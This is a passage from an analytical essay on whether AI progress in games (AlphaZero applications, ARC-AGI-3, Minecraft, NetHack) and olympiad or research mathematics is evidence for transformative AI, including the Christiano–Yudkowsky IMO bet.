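PPO's rule was still the usual starting point in late 2026. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, tested which parts of it matter. The importance ratio limits how far the model can move and corrects for the data coming from a slightly older version of the model. On arithmetic puzzles, removing the correction made little difference, while removing the limit made training unstable for most variants of GRPO. Zhang and colleagues then replaced the rule with one that skips answers the model was already very likely to give. This worked about as well as GRPO and took about 18% less time. Limiting how far the model moves still matters in language models, but PPO's method for doing so may be replaceable.

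*DeepSeek-R1* reports that tree search inspired by AlphaGo and AlphaZero was unsuccessful in the same setting. Text allows far more continuations than a board game does, and it is hard to train a network to judge a half-finished solution. In 2017, AlphaGo's search was probably much more famous than PPO.

### AlphaZero and MuZero outside games

AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2017 successor to AlphaGo, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), DeepMind argued that such programs could not be applied directly to robotics, industrial control or digital assistants because they needed to know the exact rules. DeepMind designed MuZero to remove this obstacle by learning its own model. The table lists what the two systems led to.

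| Application | Built on | Size of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Video compression, 2022 | MuZero | Files 6.3% smaller in tests, 4% in live use |
| Matrix multiplication, 2022 | AlphaZero | 47 multiplications instead of 49 for one type of 4 × 4 matrix |
| Sorting, 2023 | AlphaZero | Up to 70% faster for five items, about 1.7% for more than 250,000 |
| Formal proof, 2024 | AlphaZero | Three of six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad |

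To compress video, the program had to choose how strongly to compress each frame. This involves planning, because data used on a quiet opening scene is not available for a busy scene later. Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022), in *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, first tried penalising MuZero when a file was too large. This worked poorly, partly because each video needed a different penalty. They then made MuZero compete against its own past results. It won if it beat its average on the same video, with the size limit taking priority over picture quality.

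This made files 6.28% smaller at the same quality on 3,062 short clips. DeepMind's *MuZero's first step from research into the real world* (2022) reported an average saving of 4% on part of YouTube's live traffic. That saving is useful at YouTube's scale, but Anton Zhernov, one of the researchers, described it to Fortune (2022) as "one tiny step into the real world".

Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, turned the search for algorithms into a game called TensorGame. Each move corresponds to one multiplication, and the player tries to finish in as few moves as possible. Their agent, AlphaTensor, found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices in 47 multiplications, where the best known method had needed 49 since 1969. This method works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor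 reduced the number of multiplications needed to multiply a 4 × 5 matrix by a 5 × 5 matrix from 80 to 76.

Fawzi and colleagues had to adapt AlphaZero to TensorGame, which usually offers more than a trillion possible moves at each turn, compared with hundreds in Go. They designed a new neural network and gave it five million solved examples, which they produced by working backwards from solutions. They report that these additions made AlphaTensor substantially better than plain AlphaZero.

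In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) used a similar idea to write short sequences of processor instructions. Their agent, AlphaDev, found a way to sort three items with 17 instructions instead of 18, and five items with 42 instead of 46. Its routines for three, four and five items are now part of a standard C++ library, and Mankowitz and colleagues estimate that computers run them trillions of times a day. The speedup is up to 70% for five items but 1.7% for a very long list, probably because programs that sort long lists call these routines repeatedly but also do much other work.

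AlphaDev may not have been necessary for this gain. Mankowitz and colleagues also tried a conventional random search that made small changes to an existing program. Starting from a nearly optimal routine, this search matched AlphaDev's instruction counts for three, four and five items with less computation. AlphaDev was clearly better on routines that handle lists of varying length, but the library's maintainers adopted only the fixed-length ones.

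DeepMind announced AlphaProof, a system for formal proof, in July 2024. It combined a pretrained language model with AlphaZero's training method and wrote proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

Three of the four applications use AlphaZero, which is given the rules, and only video compression uses MuZero's ability to learn a model. MuZero needed that ability to play Atari, but the other three applications already had exact rules. All four also resemble games in that a computer can quickly try an action and score the result. These successes are good evidence that game methods can transfer to other tasks with those properties, but much weaker evidence that they can transfer to tasks such as running a business, where trials are slow and people disagree about what counts as success.

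### EfficientZero and robots

Christiano predicted that EfficientZero would not be crucial to robotics because he expected larger, better-funded teams to solve that problem, though he accepted that an outsider might beat them.

EfficientZero V2 could control simulated robots, but later agents like it mostly dropped the look-ahead search, and the leading physical robots were trained differently. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π0.5, both from 2025, started from models pretrained on images and text. They learned physical skills mainly by imitating recorded demonstrations, many by people operating robots remotely. Later that year Physical Intelligence added reinforcement learning from a robot's own attempts, but without EfficientZero's search. Many walking robots also learn by reinforcement learning, often using PPO and very large amounts of simulated practice.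 Bista lists both robotics and games among PPO's standard uses.

Christiano's prediction has held up. Roboticists found other ways to cope with scarce experience. Simulators made walking experience easy to generate, while demonstrations and pretraining reduced how much a robot had to learn by trial and error. Learning from little experience could still become more important when robots have to improve on the job.

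This is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky's view, because he had not predicted that EfficientZero would be useful for robots. A method that fails to improve robots can still belong to a line of research that leads to general AI.

### Did mastering games pay off?

Sceptics argue that AI's victories in games led to very little of economic value. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, and DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019, but neither became a significant product. During the same years, several companies that tried to automate driving or factory work struggled or closed. According to the sceptics, games gave researchers unlimited practice and a clear definition of winning, so success in them was weak evidence about messier work.

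DeepMind's record of applying its game methods elsewhere is mixed. Fortune (2020) reported that the company's breakthrough in predicting protein structures had not relied on its game techniques. In the same article, David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, suggested that MuZero might help with video compression, robots, digital assistants and proteins. An undated DeepMind page, *AlphaZero and MuZero*, lists video among the successes but describes robotics as a future challenge.

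The usual reply is that nobody should have expected a Go program to become a product. DeepMind's page describes mastering games as only "a proof of principle", with the benefits coming later through the methods. AlphaZero appeared about five years before AlphaTensor and AlphaDev, and the two methods from 2017 also took about five years to reach InstructGPT. Someone looking for these benefits in 2019 would have found almost none, but would have been wrong to conclude that the methods would never produce any.

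The reply is strongest for PPO and preference learning, because they helped turn language models into useful assistants. But it is unclear how much games contributed to these methods. Schulman and colleagues chose PPO's central rule by testing alternatives on simulated robots. Research on learning from human preferences goes back at least to 2011, and Christiano and colleagues presented their contribution as making it work at a larger scale. Other researchers were using human feedback for translation and dialogue before 2020. Atari probably sped up this work by giving researchers a demanding test that took few resources to run, but similar methods might well have appeared a few years later without it.

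### How often game methods are reused

Tracing successful applications back to their origins makes reuse seem more common than it is, because it leaves out the methods that led nowhere. A list of methods compiled for another purpose gives a fairer sample. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes five extensions of MuZero: Stochastic, Sampled, Gumbel, Unplugged and EfficientZero. Among the applications above, only AlphaTensor clearly uses one of them. It handles trillions of possible moves by sampling a few, which is the idea behind Sampled MuZero.

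A wider count adds 14 other methods well known from research on games: DQN, Double DQN, dueling networks, distributional learning, Rainbow, Go-Explore, Agent57, SimPLe, SPR, BBF, PPO, preference learning, AlphaZero and MuZero. Of these 19 methods, six have a clear role in the applications above. One of the six is distributional learning, which both AlphaTensor and the video system use to estimate how well they will do.

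The true rate of reuse is probably much lower than six in 19. PPO, preference learning and AlphaZero are on the list partly because people reused them, and most published game methods never become well known. Some reuse goes unnoticed, though, because companies don't publish everything they do and small ideas often spread without their original names. A reasonable guess is that more than 90% of published game methods never play an important part in a valuable system.

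High scores were also a poor guide to which methods would succeed. PPO had worse final scores than ACER on most of the Atari games in its own paper, and agents trained on human preferences often did worse than agents trained on the game score. Agent57 did well on the full set of games but has no role in any of these applications. PPO was easy to add to other systems, and preference learning made it possible to train for goals that nobody could write down as a formula. A forecaster who read the papers in 2017 could have noticed both advantages, but would have found it much harder to foresee how valuable they would become.

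Even a correct guess about reuse may change a forecast of transformative AI only slightly. Suppose a forecaster gives transformative AI within ten years a 20% chance, and would raise this to 30% on learning that a new game method was going to become important. If the method has a 5% chance of becoming important, and the forecast would otherwise stay at 20%, the new forecast should be

0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 20% = 20.5%

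If the forecaster gave the method a 25% chance of being reused because it seemed unusually simple and general, the result would be 22.5%. The score matters only if it changes the estimate of whether people will reuse the method. Most applications of AlphaZero and MuZero would justify an increase much smaller than ten percentage points, because improvements such as a 4% reduction in video file size do not bring transformative AI noticeably closer.

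A forecaster who waits until a method has been reused outside games avoids most of this guesswork, but by then the game result adds little evidence. In 2022, a forecaster could study InstructGPT directly, and its performance on real users' requests was far better evidence about the future of language models than PPO's Atari scores from five years earlier.

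## What it means when general-purpose models play games well

Results in games could inform a forecast even if no method carries over to other fields, as long as the systems that play well are also good at paid work. For most of the history of Atari research, they were not. Agent57 trained separately for each game, and a network that has learned only Pong can only play Pong. By 2026, some of the most striking results in games came from models that companies also pay to use for writing software.

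### Specialists and generalists at the same game

Slay the Spire is a single-player card game in which the player fights enemies with a deck and improves it along the way. An independent developer trained a game-specific agent for it, Amber Eye, using a method modelled on AlphaZero. Gigazine, a Japanese technology site, reported that the agent played 13.8 million games on a home computer in about a month. It first won after about 460,000 games and eventually won 90% of the time at the highest difficulty. AlphaDefect, an agent for the sequel, is even more specialised. According to the Japanese gaming site AUTOMATON, it uses a separate network for each of six playable characters and wins about 80% of games on a very hard setting.

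*How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) reports results from SpireClimb, an Epoch AI benchmark that covers the game and its sequel. The best general-purpose models won more than 90% of games at the easiest setting but no more than 20% at the hardest. A few months earlier, general-purpose models could barely win at all.

For a forecaster, general-purpose models' rise to a 20% win rate is more informative than Amber Eye's 90%. Amber Eye shows what a month of practice can achieve in one game that a computer can simulate quickly. Getting better at that game wouldn't enable it to write code. A general-purpose model uses the same network to play games, write programs and draft reports, so training that helps it plan over hundreds of moves may also help it do paid work.

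A game score can therefore be stronger evidence for transformative AI in 2026 than the same score was in 2020, even though the game has no more economic value. In 2020, an agent that matched a person at a game was evidence about a learning algorithm and how much practice it needed. When a general-purpose model matches a person in 2026, the result is also evidence about the abilities of a system already used across the economy.

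This inference is weaker if developers trained the model on the game or close imitations of it, because the gain may then be nearly as narrow as Amber Eye's. It is also weaker if much of the skill comes from the harness, the software that gives a model observations, memory and controls. The Decoder's *AI agents win at Slay the Spire 2* describes an agent that won three of ten games at the easiest setting, and six of ten when its harness also stored tactical rules for common situations. Ten games are too few to measure the effect well. But in a separate assessment, frontier models had won no games in any of five setups, so readers can learn little from a single win rate unless they know the harness.

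### ARC-AGI-3

A model may have read hundreds of walkthroughs of a popular game. The ARC Prize Foundation, which builds tests of general intelligence, designed ARC-AGI-3 to remove this advantage. The benchmark has 135 new games, 110 of them private. Players see a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and have at most seven kinds of action, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. Nobody tells them the rules or the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and each game waits for the player's next move, so quick reactions don't help.

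The score depends on how many actions a player needs, including those spent working out the rules. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines the score for a completed level as

level score = (human actions / agent's actions)²

The human figure is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed the level. If it is 10, an agent that takes 20 actions gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the last is worth a third of the total and the first a fifteenth. An agent can earn a little extra credit by beating the human figure, but its total for a game cannot exceed 100%.

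Squaring makes progress look more sudden. An agent that finished every level with four times as many actions as the human baseline would score about 6%. Halving its actions would raise the score to 25%, and halving them again would raise it to 100%.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers considered keeping it only if at least two of the ten solved every level. The human score of 100% therefore means that people can solve every game, but a typical person would probably score lower on the whole benchmark.

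ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that frontier AI scored 0.26% at the launch in March. The next models did little better because, as the replays in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* show, they often noticed what an action did but failed to work out how it could help them win. They also mistook new games for ones they already knew. For example, GPT-5.5 treated a puzzle about key combinations as if it were Breakout. Models sometimes completed a level with a wrong theory of the rules, which then failed on the next level.

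Scores rose steeply over the summer. The table shows results with ARC Prize's standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes.

| Model | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (at launch) | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% |

ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports the figure for Opus 5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol and also puts Anthropic's Fable models at around 20%.

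Astra's better-known score is 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this result used a different harness, which preserved the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condensed long conversations. With that harness, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It used a compact notation of its own to record where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could solve the games, but Astra was more efficient than the human baseline within six months of the launch.

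On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Opus 5 scored 30.2%, so these are the fair scores to compare. Comparing Astra's 99.9% with Opus 5's 30.2% would attribute to the model gains that came from the harness.

Human-written harnesses can distort results even more. In ARC Prize's tests, a harness designed around three public games raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another public game but left it at 0% on a different game. The *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a public-set score of 63.1% from May, when frontier models were scoring below 1% on the official test. ARC Prize doesn't treat such results as progress in general intelligence, because a person may have supplied much of the strategy. This objection applies less to Astra's 99.9%, since its harness gave it no advice about the games.

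Training on similar games is harder to rule out. ARC Prize believes that frontier models had absorbed a lot of material similar to its two earlier benchmarks. In one test, a Gemini model used those benchmarks' number code for colours although the prompt didn't mention it. For ARC-AGI-3, the designers made the private games deliberately different from the public ones. That prevents memorisation, but a company could still generate thousands of games in the same style and train on them. The benchmark was also no longer neglected. ARC Prize offered more than $2 million in prizes across two competitions in 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the 99.9% among the model's main achievements. As with Go, some of the fast progress may have come from a sudden increase in effort.

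Astra was also expensive. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $18 per completed game. That gap would matter for paid work, but it is weak evidence of what future models will cost.

### Portal, NetHack and Minecraft

Commercial games take longer than ARC-AGI-3 levels, but models can draw on what people have written about the games. In Portal, a 3D puzzle game, the player opens linked holes in walls and floors and moves through them. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* reports that Astra finished it with 3,336 tool calls, at a list price of $571. The harness supplied screenshots and the player's position, and it paused the game whenever the model was thinking, so only about two of the 24 hours were play. The run is good evidence that Astra can handle spatial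 puzzles over a long period, but it doesn't show whether Astra can react in real time. CozyBlaze, the enthusiast who set up the run, warned against treating it as a benchmark.

NetHack is a dungeon game with a vast number of rules, and death normally ends the attempt. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) describes how Astra won on 21 September after 37,140 turns, on its third attempt. NetHack is turn-based, so it didn't need to be paused while the model chose each move. In January, Kenny had tried to build a harness by hand, and several models had struggled. For the winning run, Astra wrote the harness itself, including programs for tedious tasks and files that served as memory. Kenny wrote no code and didn't read Astra's. The run was open-book, and Astra could consult material that included the game's source code, which few human players study in full.

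In each of these cases, the model had no time limit on its decisions. Astra avoided the need for quick perception in another way when it played World of Warcraft, an online role-playing game. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT-6 Astra plays World of Warcraft 'blind'* reports that the model cleared the starting area for one type of character in 40 minutes without seeing any images. It wrote software to read the server's network messages and took quest details from the server's files. A human player would have had to find the way by looking at the screen, but Astra built a route planner from the game's navigation data.

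Minecraft shows most clearly how much the interface can matter. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four copies of Google's model the goal of defeating the Ender Dragon, which requires a long series of steps, from gathering wood to finding an underground stronghold. The agents divided up the work in the game's chat and wrote 2,783 programs to control their characters. They succeeded on Easy difficulty after 27 hours and 14 minutes and 605 deaths.

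Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours* reports that an existing software library gave the agents the locations of blocks and creatures and planned their routes, so they did not have to interpret the screen. In an earlier run, a single Claude Opus 5 agent killed the dragon but relied on 37 ready-made tools. Faldor and colleagues gave their agents much less help than that, but still far more than a person gets from a monitor and a keyboard.

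Astra's own attempt at Minecraft went worse. According to Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*, it got further than any earlier system in a 141-hour test by the evaluation company Vals AI. Then an explosion destroyed the chest holding its best equipment, and it spent hours growing potatoes. Its notes include reminders about telling creatures and plants apart by colour, a problem the Gemini agents did not have. The runs also differed in the model and the number of agents, so we can't tell how much of the gap was due to the interface.

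### Where models still fall short

Julian Togelius, a researcher on AI and games, and colleagues argued in 2026 that language models fail at games they have not seen before. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) offer some of the strongest evidence for this in *AI GAMESTORE*. They used a language model to write simplified versions of 100 popular games from the Apple App Store and Steam, then had people test and correct them. They compared seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, with 106 people who each played ten games, for two minutes per game. The testing software paused the game every second so that the model could choose its next actions.

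The best model scored 8.5% of the human median. This is a geometric mean, which gives a lot of weight to failures. Suppose a model scores 30% of the human level on 65 games and 1%, the lowest score allowed, on the other 35. The ordinary average is about 20%, while the geometric mean is

30^0.65 × 1^0.35 ≈ 9%

The models made almost no progress on roughly 30–40% of the games, and usually reached about 10–30% of the human level on the rest. They did worst on games that required memory, planning or working out how the game's world behaves.

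These models were older than the ones that scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in March, so the results don't describe the frontier at the end of 2026. Astra's score on private, unfamiliar games contradicts the claim that language models can't play games they haven't seen. But ARC-AGI-3 games are turn-based, whereas many App Store games depend on timing, so models could still be poor at unfamiliar games that need fast and precise movement.

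*Claude Opus 5 just beat my text-based adventure game* describes a smaller example of the trend. Its author created a ten-room puzzle in April 2026 as a private test for new models, and Opus 5, running in the author's own harness, was the first to solve it.

*LEARN2PLAY BENCH* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 20 text games whose hidden rules often contradict common sense. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to a promotion and hard work does not. An agent plays each game five or ten times and can use what it learned in earlier attempts. Li and colleagues averaged each player's best scores.

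| Player | Average best score | Average over all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Best student on each game | 84.3 | 53.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 |
| Top three students | 79.1 | 50.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 |
| Top five students | 75.1 | 47.1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the best people still outperform the best agents. That is true of peak scores, but the comparison is demanding because it uses the best of 21 to 30 college students on each game. Both models had higher averages over all attempts than those students. Both also used a general coding harness called OpenCode. Opus 5's best score rose from 74.5 to 81.8 when Li and colleagues moved it from OpenCode to Claude Code, the harness made by its developer. A similar gain would put Opus 5.5 above the best students.

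People explored more than agents did. After a disappointing attempt, the top three students set a new personal best on their next attempt 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents, which more often repeated a strategy that had partly worked. Most models also learned more slowly when the characters or layout changed between attempts but the underlying rules stayed the same. Qwen 3.8 Max was among the exceptions, and Opus 5 slowed only a little.

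*SPEEDRUNBENCH* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency to settle for a partial success. Agents try to finish a set portion of each of nine games, including Super Mario Brothers, Pokémon and Civilization, as fast as possible. In the main test, an agent writes a complete sequence of button presses, sees the result and revises the sequence up to 200 times. In one game, agents given a slow but working route improved it by at most 12%. When they had to find a route from scratch, five of six models finished 3.8 to 4.9 times faster than they had when given the slow route.

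No agent matched a human world record, and the best average time was more than twice the record. The gap ranged from 18% in a simple platform game to almost 300% in Pokémon. World record holders may have practised one game for years, so a model could be far above the average player and still do badly on this measure. Fujinuma and colleagues did not test Astra.

### Can one number describe a model's ability?

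If game scores and useful skills rise together, there may be a single underlying ability that drives both. Anson Ho and colleagues formalised this idea in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). They gave each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and assumed that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With α = 1, it scores 73% if its capability is one point higher and 88% if it is two points higher. A larger α makes scores rise from very low to very high over a smaller range of capability. Fitting the formula to many results at once puts models and benchmarks on one scale, even models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

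If the formula held exactly, a game score would be as good a guide to a model's general ability as a coding score of equal precision. Two models with the same capability would also get the same score on every benchmark. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol are a useful test of this. On the day of Astra's launch, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that both had scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from many tests. On the same company's index for coding agents, Astra was two points ahead. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%.

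Under the formula, the gap in capability between the two models is the difference in their log odds, divided by α:

ln(0.627 / 0.373) − ln(0.078 / 0.922) ≈ 3.0

With α = 1, Astra would be three points more capable than Sol, a large difference that should also have been visible on the Intelligence Index. If ARC-AGI-3 is very steep, with α = 10, the difference would be only 0.3 points, which might not show up on an index of other tests. Squaring the action counts makes ARC-AGI-3 steeper, so a single number for general ability could still fit both results, but only if ARC-AGI-3 magnifies small differences so much that the leap from 7.8% to 62.7% reflects a modest improvement in the model. Otherwise, Astra may have improved a great deal at learning unfamiliar rules and much less at the tasks in the index.

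The game results agree with each other somewhat better. Astra, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol finish in that order on both ARC-AGI-3 and Learn2Play Bench, where they score 76.2, 74.5 and 57.0 with OpenCode. Opus 5 also reached Pokémon's first badge in 160,021 frames, while Sol took 283,474. This pattern may reflect an ability to handle unfamiliar games that is partly separate from general capability, though three models are too few to establish it. Scores also depend on the harness. Sol gained 17 points on Learn2Play Bench by moving to its developer's own harness, about as much as the gap between it and Opus 5 with OpenCode.

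A forecaster can reasonably expect a more capable model to be better at games, but better game scores are weaker evidence that a model is more capable overall. Astra's scores show that a 55-point jump in a game doesn't imply a similar jump in office work or programming.

### Whether games led or followed

In 2026, general-purpose models mostly became good at valuable tasks before they became good at games. When ARC-AGI-3 launched, companies were already selling AI coding tools on a large scale, but the models those tools used scored below 1% on the benchmark's games. Those scores were a very poor guide to whether the models were useful.

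The way models won also suggests that their skill at games came from other skills. Astra wrote software to play NetHack and World of Warcraft, and the Gemini team defeated the Ender Dragon by writing and debugging programs. Faldor and colleagues present Minecraft as a test of long-term coding and teamwork, which they say complex software and business tasks also require. Even the final rise in Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score, from 62.7% to 99.9%, came from letting it use features its developer had designed for managing long conversations.

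ARC Prize offers its first benchmark, a set of visual puzzles with no commercial value, as a counterexample. Language models did poorly on it for years while their scores on other tests rose, then improved sharply in late 2024, when models trained to reason at length arrived. Coding agents based on such models became major products over the following year. On this account, progress on a low-value test was an early sign of an economically important change.

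The puzzles did not cause that change, but they could still help a forecaster predict it. However, many benchmarks were available in 2024, and it is easier to tell afterwards which one gave the right signal. ARC-AGI-3, from the same designers, did not reflect the value that coding agents already had in March 2026.

Forecasters should also avoid counting the same progress twice. If better coding allowed Astra to win at NetHack, someone who has already raised a forecast because of its coding results has little reason to raise it again for NetHack. ARC-AGI-3 may add more evidence, because it requires models to work out an unstated goal and most coding tests don't. If lack of that ability has been holding models back at work, they should soon improve at jobs with incomplete instructions by more than their coding scores would suggest.

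## Mathematics as a second test of the inference

Olympiad mathematics is as clearly a low-value domain as Atari, because nobody pays for solutions to problems the organisers have already solved. AI has improved at mathematics very quickly. In July 2024 the best systems reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and in November 2026 a mathematician working with a general-purpose model proved the Riemann hypothesis. Some forecasters now expect AI to transform the world sooner, partly because of this progress.

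### The olympiad bet

The IMO is an annual competition for school students, who have 4.5 hours on each of two days to solve three problems. In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky gave probabilities for an AI winning a gold medal. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) sets out the terms: an AI built before the competition had to win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, within the human time limits. Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky above 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which he defined as usually the sixth.

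Before the 2025 competition, Christiano posted rules on the prediction-market page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The AI could write its proofs in ordinary or formal language, and an incomplete solution would earn nothing. A company could not adjust its system after seeing the problems, or make a hundred full attempts and report the best. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible.

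Christiano had also written down in 2022 what he would conclude from a gold medal. It would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%:

old odds = 0.25 / 0.75 = 0.33

new odds = 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67

This is a likelihood ratio of 2, from someone who had dismissed a jump on Atari because the task had so little economic relevance. Economic value can't explain the difference, since he described theorem proving as "relatively low-impact" too. He presumably thought that hard proofs required an ability closer to what transformative AI would need. To be consistent, he also had to lower his forecast slightly if no AI won gold. With an 8% chance of gold, the lower forecast x satisfies

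0.08 × 40% + 0.92 × x = 25%

which gives about 23.7%.

On 19 July 2025 OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei announced that an experimental language model had reached gold-medal standard on that year's International Math Olympiad problems. Willison (2025) quotes the conditions in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*: two 4.5-hour sessions, no tools or internet, and proofs in natural language. The model solved five of the six problems. Christiano later confirmed that Yudkowsky had won the bet.

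Yudkowsky had given the result twice the probability Christiano had, so he earned what Christiano called one bit of credit. If no AI had won, Christiano would have earned about an eighth of a bit, because his probability for that outcome was only 1.1 times Yudkowsky's (0.92 / 0.84). Even a factor of two may overstate the evidence the bet provided about their theories, since neither man had studied the question carefully. Yudkowsky's 16% was also not especially bold. One commenter thought most deep learning researchers would have given a higher probability, and another reported betting a prediction market down from 58% to 40%.

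The model failed on the sixth and hardest problem, which fit Christiano's forecast. He attributed his first, much lower estimates for a gold medal to people's tendency to overrate the difficulty of tasks in their own field. But he had raised those estimates within a week, before any new AI results. He wrote that public progress in mathematics had since been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

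Christiano had expected that if an AI did win, it might well be a specialised theorem prover in a year with convenient problems. Wei stressed that OpenAI had not used a "narrow, task-specific methodology". The medal was therefore stronger evidence about general-purpose models than the bet required. Christiano had also said that a gold medal might raise his probability of an abrupt takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that engineering effort and social factors limit progress more than the steady scaling of machine learning does. A medal won by a general-purpose model from one of the best-funded laboratories is weaker evidence for that than one won by a clever specialised prover would have been.

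The bet provided little evidence about whether progress is continuous in fields with many researchers and heavy investment. Christiano had warned that it would not test this, because theorem proving had attracted little investment. There was also almost no earlier trend against which to measure a jump.

### From olympiad problems to the Riemann hypothesis

Every olympiad problem has a fairly short solution that somebody already knows, while an open research problem might need a new idea or have no solution that anyone could find. AI systems moved from olympiad problems to open research problems in stages.

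| Date | Result | System |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Silver-medal standard at the IMO | DeepMind's systems, including AlphaProof |
| July 2025 | Gold-medal standard at the IMO | OpenAI's experimental language model |
| Late 2025 | A version of Erdős problem 124 | Harmonic's Aristotle |
| 20 May 2026 | The Erdős unit distance conjecture | OpenAI's language model |
| 8 September 2026 | The Navier–Stokes problem | OpenAI's internal model |
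| 6 October 2026 | The quasi-Riemann hypothesis | OpenAI's model |
| 20 November 2026 | The Riemann hypothesis | Anthropic's Claude, with Levent Alpöge |

The early research results were modest. Paul Erdős left more than a thousand open problems, some of which few people had ever tried to solve. *AI首次獨立破解30年數學懸案！* (2025), in the Taiwanese magazine 科學人, reports that the mathematician Thomas Bloom found Aristotle's solution to problem 124 short and relatively easy, and thought it might have appeared in the training data. A stronger result came on the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026) describes it as the first somewhat famous problem that a language model resolved.

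The Navier–Stokes problem is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize. The problem is to determine whether smooth fluid motion in three dimensions can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that it can, along with a computer-checkable version in Lean. OpenAI did not seek the prize. According to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI Says Internal AI System Solved Longstanding Navier-Stokes Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents worked at once and produced roughly 130 billion tokens (pieces of words). At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, that output would cost $1.3 million, which is more than the prize.

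The agents took 88 hours, which makes the advance look more sudden than it was. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked on the problem for almost a year with AI tools from Anthropic and OpenAI, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's acknowledgement that it launched its effort after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved. Someone who hears that a problem has just become solvable has a much better reason to spend heavily on it.

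The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is a claim about where a particular function equals zero, which determines how regularly prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof in 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after several independent programs had checked it. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof to 76,000 lines, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #196* (2026).

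Claude had human help. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge chose the general direction and Claude then worked out technical steps, some of which used mathematics he had not mastered. People may also have been able to solve the problem unaided. On the same day, Alessandro Masullo released an incomplete proof after nearly 12 years of work without AI, and bdnews24's *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026) reports that his former supervisor considered it credible.

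Few people had expected the proof so soon. In October the mathematician Terence Tao had speculated that a proof might come in 2050 with AI's help. Understanding AI reports that superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting competitions, gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

It is hard to say whether this was a jump, because mathematics has no equivalent of a human-normalized score. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating called the quasi-Riemann result "a colossal shock" and the full proof "several orders of magnitude more shocking", according to Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* (2026). But shock depends on what people expected. A famous problem is either solved or unsolved, so models that improve steadily can go from no visible success on it to solving it within a month. Easier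 results in the preceding year did give some warning.

### Patel's inference

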